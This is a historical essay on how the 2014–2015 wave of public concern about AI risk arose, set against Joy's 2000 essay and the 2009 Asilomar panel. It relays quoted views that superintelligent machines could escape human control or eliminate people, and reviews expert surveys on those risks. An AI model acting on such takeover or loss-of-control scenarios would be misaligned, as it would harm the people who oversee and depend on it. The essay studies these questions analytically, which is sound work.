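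Wozniak said he agreed with Hawking and Musk that the future would be "scary and very bad for people". According to Fox Business' *3 Things Apple Inc's Co-Founder Steve Wozniak Wants You To Know*, he thought that people would build devices to take care of everything, and that these devices would eventually think faster than people and get rid of the slow humans to run companies more efficiently. He wondered whether people would end up as gods, family pets or ants. He did not mention any AI program in the passages that spread through the press.

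Wozniak also thought machines might surpass human intellect in 30 years, or by about 2045, according to Trusted Reviews' *Apple's Steve Wozniak*. That is close to what the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey had expected, so it isn't evidence that the latest results had led him to expect this unusually soon.

Wozniak changed his mind within about three months. At a technology forum in June 2015, he said that robots would be smart enough to realise they needed people and would look after them. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* quotes him as saying that he'd had the idea "a few years ago" and had started feeding his dog fillet steak and chicken, because he wanted to treat others as he would like to be treated. So he had thought that machines would become our masters before the 2014–2015 wave of concern. His pessimism seems to have been new in March, and he attributed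 it to Hawking and Musk. Since he dropped it so easily, it probably didn't rest on anything he had learned about a particular system.

### Altman did mention the video games

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, is a good comparison because he followed AI companies closely and wrote at length without an interviewer. He also wrote about AI twice, once before most of the wave and once after.

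In his 2014 blog post *AI*, Altman recalled telling a friend that artificial intelligence was the trend people were probably ignoring. He wrote that several private "or recently acquired" companies were making impressive progress towards general AI, but that the good ones were very secretive. He presumably meant DeepMind, among others. He thought AI would probably fail, though people were too pessimistic about its chances, and he did not warn about it in the post. He hoped that computers would become good at doing things while people became good at thinking.

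In February 2015 Sam Altman began a two-part blog post by explaining why people should fear machine intelligence. His reasons were close to those in Bostrom's book, which he recommended. He argued that a machine could wipe people out without hating them, just as people wash their hands without ill will towards bacteria. He also wrote that, as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. The LessWrong page *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reprints both parts of the post.

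In a footnote at the very end of the second part, about how to guess when such machines might arrive, Altman wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning had both done better than he expected. His examples were programs that caption photographs of complex scenes and software that beats people at video games it has never seen, using only the screen and the controls. He was "always surprised how unimpressed most people seem with these results". He did not name DeepMind, but the second example was very likely its Atari work.

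The technical explanation is therefore partly right about at least one speaker. The results affected Altman's estimate of how close the danger was, but he didn't give them as a reason for thinking AI was dangerous. In the first part he had even written that forty years of research had brought little progress on learning and creativity, the parts that seemed really hard.

When he wrote the first of his two posts, in 2014, he already knew that secretive companies were making impressive progress, but this interested him without alarming him. By the second he was afraid, and he had read *Superintelligence* and was sending his drafts to people such as Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI. He may also have learned more about DeepMind in the meantime, from Thiel or from the press.

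### Whom they cited

| Speaker and date | Occasion | AI advances mentioned | People and books mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and co-authors, April–May 2014 | Release of *Transcendence* | Self-driving cars, *Jeopardy!*, Siri, Google Now, Cortana | Good, Vinge, the economics book *The Second Machine Age* |
| Hawking, December 2014 | BBC question about his speech software | Only the "primitive" AI already in use | None in the reported remarks |
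| Gates, 21 January 2015 | Levy's question about the "raging debate" | None | Musk, Joy |
| Gates, 28 January 2015 | A Reddit user's question about superintelligence | None | Musk |
| Altman, from February 2015 | His own blog | Photo captioning, learning video games from the screen, and older examples such as chess | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| Wozniak, March 2015 | Newspaper interview, also about Apple | None in the quoted remarks | Hawking, Musk |
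| Gates, 29 March 2015 | Panel with Musk and Li | None in the quoted remarks | Musk, *Superintelligence* |

From January 2015 on, every speaker in the table cited someone who had already warned about AI. We would expect this if the worry was spreading from one well-known person to another. It fits the explanations based on the book and the organisers better than the technical one.

Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, a column written after July 2015, claimed that Gates, Hawking and Musk were all responding to an initiative by Tegmark. This is probably about right for Hawking's article. It can't be the origin of Musk's worry, which went back to his conversation with Hassabis in 2012, before FLI existed. For Gates, the only evidence is timing. His interview with Levy came out ten days after FLI's letter and six days after the news of Musk's gift, so Tegmark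 had helped to create the debate that Levy was asking about. The columnist also said the subject had become timely because of self-driving cars, drones and robots that could walk.

### How much the silence about DeepMind proves

None of the people quoted in the table were asked what first made them worry about AI. Levy asked Gates which side he was on, and Gates answered in those terms. The BBC asked Hawking about software. The table has no quotation about DeepMind, but it might have had one if either interviewer had asked about video games.

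People also cite someone else's view in place of their own reasons. Saying that he agrees with Stephen Hawking is easier for Wozniak than explaining why a self-improving machine would be hard to control, and more likely to convince a reader. Gates may have mentioned Musk for the same reason, or because Musk was sitting beside him in Boao. People may also forget, or never know, what first changed their minds. Over two years of litigation, Musk gave three different turning points for his own worry.

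So the speakers' silence should count for something, but not much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader at first thinks it is equally likely that DeepMind did or did not move the authors of the Hawking article. If DeepMind had moved them, perhaps there was a 40% chance that they would mention it. If it hadn't, they might still have used it as an example, say with a chance of 10%. They would then leave it out 60% of the time if DeepMind had moved them and 90% of the time if it hadn't. Having seen that they left it out, the reader should put the probability that DeepMind moved them at

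$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.4.$$

The silence lowers the probability from 50% to 40%. The drop should be even smaller for an answer as short as Gates's on Reddit. Readers also can't multiply the effect by the number of silent speakers, because several were repeating one another.

Most people who heard about AI risk in these months heard about it from Hawking, Musk, Gates or Wozniak. Apart from Musk's comment, which soon disappeared, the warnings they heard did not mention DeepMind or its Atari program. If the program helped to spread alarm among the general public, it must have done so by influencing the speakers themselves.

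## Whether the researchers closest to the results were alarmed

Hawking, Gates and Wozniak were not experts on machine learning, so they may have omitted DeepMind only because they had not followed its work. The researchers who built learning programs were best able to judge the ImageNet and Atari results. If those results were alarming in themselves, these researchers should have reacted first.

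Most of the researchers closest to the results were not alarmed. In 2014 and 2015, several of the best known told reporters that the fears were far-fetched. A minority of AI researchers did worry, but most of those whose worry can be dated were already worried before deep learning's first big success.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The most quoted dismissal came from Baidu's Andrew Ng. His interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, was out by 27 February 2015, when Siegel (2015) shared it on a robotics website. That was two days after DeepMind presented the *Nature* version of its Atari work. Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He added that people might colonise Mars and pollute it badly in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything useful about that now.

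Ng's reasons came from his own field. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had read nearly all the text that exists in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He was more worried about job losses. A year later, according to Fortune (2016), he repeated the comparison with Mars and said he had no objection to committees on killer robots but didn't want to sit on one.

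LeCun, at Facebook, was less dismissive of the idea that human-level AI would come. "It's clearly a matter of time," he said in February 2014, two months before the Hawking article, in Piatetsky's (2014) *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*. But in 2015 he told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that some things were so far off that people could write science fiction about them but didn't need to worry yet. In Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, he added that machines would not want to dominate anyone unless people built that desire into them, and he saw no reason to do so.

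Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, similarly thought the frightening stories confused intelligence with autonomy, because they assumed a smart computer would develop a will of its own. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him alongside Ng, LeCun and Michael Littman of Brown University, who was more concerned about trading programs crashing the economy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years.

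Musk had claimed that the leading AI companies recognised the danger, but Vicarious, which he had invested in, did not seem worried. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) asked the company how much effort it put into guarding against superintelligence, and concluded from its reply that it was making none.

The argument about goals is a weak answer to Bostrom, because the machine he describes needs only a badly chosen goal to be dangerous, not a will of its own. It also doesn't depend on ImageNet or Atari, since LeCun and Etzioni could have made it in any decade. The argument about timing is more relevant here, because Ng and LeCun knew the recent results very well and still thought human-level AI was far away.

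### What the critics conceded

The researchers at the NIPS banquet in December 2014 agreed to join the debate because of the publicity, not because their own results had frightened them. The organiser who described the evening was more concerned about privacy and the use of people's data. The 2015 conference included a symposium on the social effects of algorithms, covering both long-term fears and immediate problems. LeCun proposed a January 2016 meeting in New York on the future of AI.

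The open letter served a similar purpose for some of the people involved. Bart Selman, who had helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting, said the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni, who called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", was among the signatories, according to *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015), so signing evidently didn't require sharing that fear.

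Several critics thought the long-term danger deserved some study. LeCun said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people should still design precautions, as biologists had done before genetic engineering became common. Etzioni told Khatchadourian that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions, though he wanted to see evidence that the day was near. In January 2016, Bengio told Knight (2016) in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* that machines were "still so stupid" and that he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and unemployment. But he agreed that people ought to be discussing the eventual consequences.

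Bengio had apparently become more sympathetic to concerns about AI risk during the previous year. One of his doctoral students wrote in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a LessWrong discussion of that interview, that Bengio's view had shifted after several conversations between them. If so, those conversations influenced him at least as much as any research result.

### The researchers who were already worried

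In May 2015 a blogger who had been interested in AI risk since 2007 answered the Marginal Revolution post with a list of eminent researchers who took the subject seriously. The blogger included only people who had made several strong statements about it and were either professors with many highly cited papers or respected scientists in industry. The list contained ten living researchers, plus Good and the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

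Some experts were worried, but that doesn't show they were reacting to recent results. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision in London, said his interest dated to 2006. He attributed it partly to Kurzweil's writing and partly to progress he had seen in computer vision and robotics. Technical progress did influence him, then, but years before the ImageNet win. David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher in Chicago, had led the group studying long-term control on the panel that met at Asilomar in 2009. He told Khatchadourian that it would be hubris to say he was 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years.

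The list also grouped people who feared superintelligence with people who only expected it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted that machines would surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Richard Sutton, the reinforcement-learning pioneer, said that future AIs would not be under human control and that society should prepare for this. Khatchadourian reported that Sutton put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 25% and the chance that it would never arrive at 10%.

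Stuart Russell is the most important case because he helped write the Hawking article. He began speaking publicly about the danger at an AI conference in 2013, after the ImageNet win but before the Atari preprint, so the Atari program can't have first prompted him to do so. His 1994 textbook had already ended with a chapter called "What if we succeed?", according to *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, an account of a lecture he gave in Cambridge in May 2015.

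In that lecture Russell said that human-level AI was not imminent and refused to give a date. He compared ignoring safety for that reason to driving towards a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol first. Like Bostrom, he feared a machine that made very competent decisions in pursuit of slightly wrong aims.

Recent progress probably did make the old question more pressing for Russell. He told Khatchadourian that nearly all his contemporaries had seen advances they hadn't expected, citing a four-legged robot that recovered its balance after a kick. This supports a broad version of the technical explanation, in which progress across the whole field mattered and DeepMind's part in it was small. *AI and Uncertainty* tells a better-known story about Russell, who was listening to a choral piece on the Paris Metro in the winter of 2014 when he had an idea about how to build AI that helps people without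 giving it a fixed objective. The story doesn't explain why he became concerned, because the idea was a possible solution to a problem he already took seriously.

Many deep-learning researchers were slow to listen to Russell. The Montreal student remembers colleagues dismissing him as a representative of old-fashioned AI, from before machine learning took over. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) also notes that some people in mainstream AI dismissed concerns like his. Russell's worry therefore gave newspaper readers good evidence that an expert took AI risk seriously, but it was less persuasive to the people producing the new results.

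### Shane Legg's milestone

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg is the best example of an insider who was worried. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* dates his LessWrong interview to a year after DeepMind was formed. When the interviewer asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, Legg said the probability of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

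The interviewer also asked what achievement would convince Legg that human-level AI was less than five years away. He suggested a machine that could learn to play a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between games. He said this in 2011, two years before the Atari preprint.

The Atari program fit the first half of that description well but did not fit the second half at all, since DeepMind had to train a new network for every game. By Legg's standard, the program was a real step towards human-level AI but not yet a sign that human-level AI was close. Someone who shared his views in December 2013 therefore had good reason to take the preprint seriously.

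But the program can't have caused Legg's fear, because he gave the interview before DeepMind had built it. He was also unusual in having written down beforehand what would count as progress. Khatchadourian reports that many people in AI saw at once that the Atari results were important, but they could easily have seen no danger in them.

### Hinton's conversation with Bostrom

In the first half of 2015, Hinton gave the keynote at a machine-learning meeting at the Royal Society in London. Khatchadourian overheard him talking to Bostrom afterwards. Hinton said he did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and was "in the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked what he meant, he said political systems would use AI to terrorise people.

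Bostrom then asked Hinton why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian asked him whether people could control such a machine. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents, and said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

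So the man whose laboratory had won the ImageNet challenge already accepted much of the case for AI risk. He disagreed with the people giving warnings mainly about when human-level AI would arrive, and perhaps about whether a warning would do any good. A reporter who had asked him only about the date could have quoted him as a sceptic. This is a reason to be careful with the other dismissals, most of which survive as a few sentences chosen by a journalist.

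### What the surveys found

Quotations also give no idea of how common a view was. Two surveys provide some numbers, although neither took place during the wave.

Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to answer a short online questionnaire between November 2012 and May 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" and how good or bad its long-term effect on humanity would be.

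| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
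| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

The overall figures lean towards the views of the AGI enthusiasts, who supplied 42% of the replies. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, who mostly did technical work, gave catastrophe a much lower probability. Even so, an average of 8% is surprisingly high for people whose colleagues were telling the press not to worry. A few very high answers may have raised the average, and giving a probability in a survey takes less conviction than acting on it.

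People who thought the subject silly may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered, but got only three more replies. Those three did not expect human-level AI to arrive especially late, which is somewhat reassuring, but three replies are too few to rule out the bias.

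The survey also shows that the ImageNet win had done little to change expectations among these groups. Müller and Bostrom asked which kinds of research might contribute most to such a machine, and let people choose as many as they liked. Only 40% chose neural networks, while 48% chose cognitive science. The most-cited authors answered seven months after the win. They were an older group because the ranking counted citations from all years.

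Researchers had also considered AI dangerous at times when the field was doing badly. According to Müller and Bostrom, the AI pioneer Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in 1973. About half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a group much closer to the new results. They wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, which should have reduced the bias that worried Müller and Bostrom.

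About two-thirds of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and the median career was only six years long. They gave a median probability of 5% to an outcome as bad as human extinction and 20% to an extremely good one.

Grace and her colleagues then showed the researchers an extract from Russell's argument about highly advanced AI. Asked whether it pointed to an important problem, 70% said the problem was at least moderately important, but only 5% put it among the most important in the field. Asked about the value of working on it at the time, 63% said it was less valuable than working on other problems. If the same people answered both questions, then at least

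$$70\% + 63\% - 100\% = 33\%$$

of them thought that the problem was real and that it could wait. The blogger had suspected in 2015 that sceptics and believers disagreed mostly about when to start preparing, and these answers fit that well.

They also fit Popular Science's description of extremely worried researchers as an "extreme minority". But only 11% of researchers said that Russell's problem was not real, and nearly half wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI.

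### Why the surveys do not show a change of opinion

It is almost certainly a mistake to treat the two surveys as measurements before and after the wave. On that reading, the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2040 to about 2061, which would mean that researchers became more cautious during the most impressive years in the field's history.

Grace and colleagues set a much higher standard. They asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whereas Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. Müller and Bostrom also surveyed many philosophers and AGI enthusiasts, while Grace and colleagues surveyed only people who had published machine-learning papers.

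Small changes in wording also had very large effects. When Grace and her colleagues asked about machines that could do all tasks, the forecast for a 50% chance was 45 years, but it was 122 years when they asked other respondents about all occupations, which is logically much the same thing. If rewording a question can add 77 years, a difference of 21 years between surveys with different definitions and different people means very little.

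The surveys were also badly timed for measuring the effect of the Atari results. Müller and Bostrom finished their survey before the Atari preprint came out. By the time Grace and her colleagues began theirs, their respondents had seen AlphaGo and had been hearing warnings from Musk and Hawking for two years. A change between the surveys could have come from the results or from the publicity.

### What the researchers' calm says about the cause

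The dismissals count against the simplest technical explanation, that anyone who understood the ImageNet and Atari results could see that AI had become dangerous. The people who understood them best mostly saw useful progress on hard problems. In the Montreal laboratory, only the student was alarmed. People who found the results frightening usually already held other beliefs that made them seem so, such as Legg's expectation that human-level AI was a few decades away.

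Results that don't alarm experts can still alarm outsiders. Bengio told Knight that many years of small improvements lay behind advances that looked magical to everyone else. He thought people saw the demonstrations, connected them with science fiction and became afraid. Brooks similarly thought that people were mistaking real advances in one part of AI for progress towards a complete mind. Both therefore thought the recent results had caused the fear because people misunderstood them. This gives some support to the technical explanation, and it comes from people who had no wish to encourage the alarm. But neither had studied how the public came to worry, and the famous speakers mostly cited books and one another.

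The researchers also had an interest in protecting their field. In part of the IEEE Spectrum interview reprinted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, LeCun recalls that AI had gone through several "winters", when support collapsed, because people had promised things they couldn't deliver. Talk of superintelligence raised the same expectations as a boastful press release. Ng and LeCun also ran research for large companies that would hardly have welcomed a statement that their products might lead to human extinction.

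This motive probably affected what they said in public, but it doesn't fully explain their views. LeCun objected just as strongly to the flattering claim that deep learning works like the brain. The researchers in the 2016 survey answered confidentially, and most of them still thought the problem could wait. Legg had talked about extinction even though he had more to lose from such talk than most.

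### Whether the critics were right

The leading researchers' dismissal of AI risk is equally informative about what caused the wave of concern whether or not they were right. If they were calm in 2015, their results had not alarmed them, even if the results should have.

Some of them later decided they should have worried sooner. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Bengio began warning about the risk of extinction that year and turned much of his research towards safety. Both were responding largely to progress in language models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

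Their reversals suggest that strong enough technical results could alarm leading researchers. Hinton mainly changed his estimate of when machines would become more intelligent than people, since he had already told Khatchadourian in 2015 that people would struggle to control such a machine. ImageNet and Atari had not been enough to change that estimate. He also waited until he had left Google to speak freely, so a researcher's job could affect how openly they warned people.

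LeCun and Ng did not follow them. In 2025 both still argued that fears of AI destroying humanity were greatly exaggerated, and LeCun thought that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. But Ng's guess that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away looks much less plausible now, because AI has advanced much faster than he or most of his colleagues expected.

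## Why the warnings of 2000 and 2009 started no comparable wave

Bill Joy, a highly respected engineer, warned about intelligent machines in a 2000 essay that got enormous press coverage. In 2009, leading AI researchers discussed the long-term dangers of their field, and the New York Times put the story on its front page. Neither episode led to anything like the letter and the grants of 2015, which suggests that a frightening argument from an eminent person was not enough to bring AI risk into the mainstream.

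### A conversation in a hotel bar

Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) writes in *Why the future doesn't need us* that he became anxious in the autumn of 1998, in a hotel bar after a technology conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would turn into robots or merge with them, and Searle was objecting that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book to read. Like Musk in the SpaceX canteen fourteen years later, Joy started to worry because of what an enthusiast told him, rather than anything he had seen a machine do.

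The passage in the book that troubled Joy most predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually society would be too complicated for people to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy turned the page and found that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered him criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. The danger Kaczynski described differs from Bostrom's because the machines don't need to want or seize anything.

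Joy then widened the argument to robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of molecules). He thought they were more dangerous than earlier inventions because their products could copy themselves. An engineered germ can spread, and so might a tiny machine or an intelligent robot, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A small group might also be able to misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, while building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and large facilities.

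His case for intelligent robots depended on faster chips. He had expected chips to stop improving in about 2010, until a physicist told him in 1999 that electronics built from single molecules was now practical. He therefore extended the trend to 2030. If computing power doubles every eighteen months for thirty years, it grows by a factor of

$$2^{30/1.5} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000,$$

and a million is the figure Joy gave. He thought computers that powerful would make an intelligent robot possible.

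Joy's essay contains almost nothing about progress in AI apart from a mention of the first pet robots. He wrote that machines' ability to "think" was "so clearly absent" in his own work that he had always thought intelligent machines were very far off. A graduate student in AI pointed out the gap in a letter to Wired (*Rants & Raves*, 2000), writing that much AI research didn't use the full power of existing computers because the real bottleneck was understanding how intelligence works.

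Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge, modeled on the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that it would be harder to check whether companies were obeying such a rule, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.

### How people answered Joy

The magazine went on sale on 13 March 2000, and the New York Times reporter John Markoff covered the essay the same day. Markoff (2000) explained that the warning was striking because it came from a leader of the computer industry, while most such warnings came from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Within five days Joy had appeared on CNN, Fox News, *Good Morning America* and four other broadcasters, according to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*. The Times of London reported comparisons with Einstein's 1939 letter to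 President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Joy also heard from fourteen-year-olds in a small Italian town, who wrote to thank him.

Wired printed replies to Joy's essay from 85 readers. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post on a mailing list whose members had been attacking the essay, expressed disappointment that most were favourable. But some of the best-informed readers worried more about the essay's other dangers than about AI. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the real dangers came from biotechnology. A manager at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto thought genetic engineering deserved about as much caution as plutonium and found robots less worrying. Joy had made AI one of three dangers, and many people found it the least believable.

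People who worked on AI were mostly unimpressed. The maker of a well-known chatbot complained that most people in robotics and AI were "barely scratching out a living" and did not need the bad publicity. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports that Raj Reddy, founder of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, expected none of Joy's or Kurzweil's predictions to come true. He did not think society would spend billions of dollars on robots that surpassed people. That was a reasonable view in 2000, though companies have since spent far more than that on AI.

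Silicon Valley showed little interest either. Three weeks after the essay came out, Joy conceded to Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, that "there has not been a broad outpouring of concern within the industry." Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology expert, told her that giving up the research would be foolish because other countries would continue it.

John Seely Brown, Xerox's chief scientist, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, wrote the most careful reply. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) argued that Joy had looked at technology and left out society. Futurists in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protests, regulation and treaties had drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. Brown and Duguid expected similar forces to restrain the new technologies. This is a reasonable answer to someone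 who thinks disaster is inevitable, but a weaker reason to relax, because the protesters and regulators acted only after somebody had alarmed them. Brown and Duguid themselves accepted that warnings like Joy's were part of how society protects itself.

They had a simpler answer about robots, whose intelligence they called "profoundly hampered by their inability to learn in any significant way". Computer science, they wrote, was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old. The claim about learning was too sweeping even in 2000, since TD-Gammon had taught itself backgammon years earlier, but few readers would have objected. By 2014 that claim was much harder to make, and sceptics such as Ng had to argue instead that machines learned too slowly and needed too much data.

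### What came of the essay

Many people were willing to help. Wired reported that readers had offered their time and money to spread the word. One of them, a consultant, thought of asking ordinary citizens to email the White House, then wondered, "But what would we say?" Larry Smarr, a computer scientist who had helped organise a 1980s education campaign about nuclear war, suggested a conference like the one biologists had held at Asilomar in 1975 on the risks of altering genes. The head of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences wrote that the academy planned serious long-term studies.

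Several discussions took place, but people who came away worried had no letter to sign and no research grant to apply for. That April, Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec took part in a symposium at Stanford, which Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* praised as the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. According to a newspaper column copied in *Re: Bill Joy again*, Joy's essay was the starting point for a forum at Grace Cathedral in early 2001, whose sponsors included a science association, the cathedral and the local Episcopal diocese.

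Joy also never published a book on the subject. He told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he had written two manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought people no longer needed after the attacks of September 2001. The second was about what to do, and he wasn't satisfied with his own proposals. He said the most interesting critics of his essay had asked what to do, but that including solutions would have made it less striking. He may have been right, but the lack of solutions probably helps to explain why the essay had so little effect.

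Joy had become a venture capitalist by 2006, and Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, reports that his firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemics, starting with bird flu, rather than for AI. That was twenty times Musk's later gift to FLI. Of the three dangers in his essay, Joy had chosen the biological one, for which he could already name the missing vaccines, drugs and tests.

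### Asilomar, 2009

AI researchers eventually met at Asilomar, but they did so to calm people down. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said that researchers would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He also said that technologists were replacing religion and that some of their ideas resembled the Rapture. As with the open letter six years later, the experts were responding to a public discussion that others had begun.

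AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman. Several others, including Dietterich, Ng and Etzioni, were prominent again in 2015.

The panel split into three groups, on long-term control, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of emails and phone calls, they met at Asilomar in February 2009. The chairs liked the parallel with the biologists' 1975 meeting there but warned against taking it too far. In 1975 biologists had just learned to modify genes and had stopped some experiments until they could agree on rules. AI research had no similar urgency, and Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that AI scientists openly called their progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

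Their report was largely reassuring. The panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control, and the group on long-term control proposed telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panel also wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely one was. *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post, reports a less relaxed view from McAllester, who said that computers would definitely out-think people one day, possibly within a couple of decades.

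Most readers learned of the panel from Markoff's New York Times story, published in late July, shortly before the panel's report. Markoff opened with scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, and a photograph of a robot had a caption about whether today's servant might be tomorrow's master. Further down, he wrote that the researchers had generally discounted superintelligence and were more concerned about criminals, jobs and robots that kill. The blogger, who knew several panel members, thought the story read a bit like bad science fiction. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor on the panel, told the newspaper that the meeting had changed his thinking, but the issue he now wanted to speak out about was the collection of personal data.

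Little happened after the panel presented its conclusions, which it did in a one-hour session in July 2009, according to the conference programme (IJCAI, 2009). The chairs called their August report "interim", and it still had that label when a book reprinted it three years later. Horvitz wanted a more permanent study, but he writes in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) that he approached Stanford only in early 2014, five years after Asilomar. Loss of control was one of eighteen topics he suggested, and he hoped that research might reduce people's anxiety, perhaps by showing that the worst outcomes were infeasible.

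### The three episodes side by side

| | Joy's essay, 2000 | AAAI panel, 2009 | The 2014–2015 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | One admired engineer, on three dangers | 25 AI researchers, mostly reassuring | Hawking, Musk and Gates, with some AI researchers |
| Book-length argument | Joy's own book never appeared | None from the panel | *Superintelligence* |
| What researchers could do | Give up some research | Study how to verify complex systems | Study how to make AI robust and beneficial |
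| Donors | No fund for AI safety | No fund attached to the panel | Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy |
| Organisation to follow up | None of Joy's own | AAAI, which wanted to calm the public | FLI, with FHI, MIRI and CSER |
| Visible progress in AI | Chess in 1997, and faster chips | Disappointing, by researchers' own account | Deep learning, self-driving cars, digital assistants |
| Competing news | The dot-com crash | The financial crisis | Ebola, Ukraine, Islamic State |

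Joy's essay shows that a famous warning was not enough on its own. Hawking was famous almost everywhere, while Joy was known mainly to people who followed technology, and more people spoke out in 2014–2015. But Joy was on television all week, so a lack of publicity is probably not why his essay failed.

The panel is a weaker test of the same point because it was hardly a warning. It is more useful as evidence of what AI researchers thought when progress in their field seemed slow.

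A factor that explains the difference by itself should be missing from both earlier episodes and present in 2014–2015. A lack of competing news doesn't fit, since there was plenty in all three periods. The attacks of September 2001 drew attention away from Joy's subject, but they came eighteen months after his essay, while the organisers of 2015 needed less than nine months to get from the Hawking article to the Puerto Rico meeting. A constructive remedy doesn't fit either, because the 2009 panel had already recommended research on verification, one of the four headings in the paper attached to the 2015 letter.

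The remaining explanations are the book, the organisers and their donors, and progress in AI. All three were missing or weak in 2000 and 2009 but present by 2015, so comparing the three episodes can't separate their effects. The earlier episodes also influenced the later ones. Gates still remembered Joy's essay fifteen years later, and the letter's signatories cited the panel, so some of the success of 2015 may be a delayed result of the earlier attempts.

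### Progress or organisation

The best evidence that progress made the difference comes from Selman, who saw both periods from inside the field. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalls that the panel of 2008–09 saw no great urgency and found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The slides almost certainly come from the Puerto Rico meeting, where he spoke in a session with the same title.

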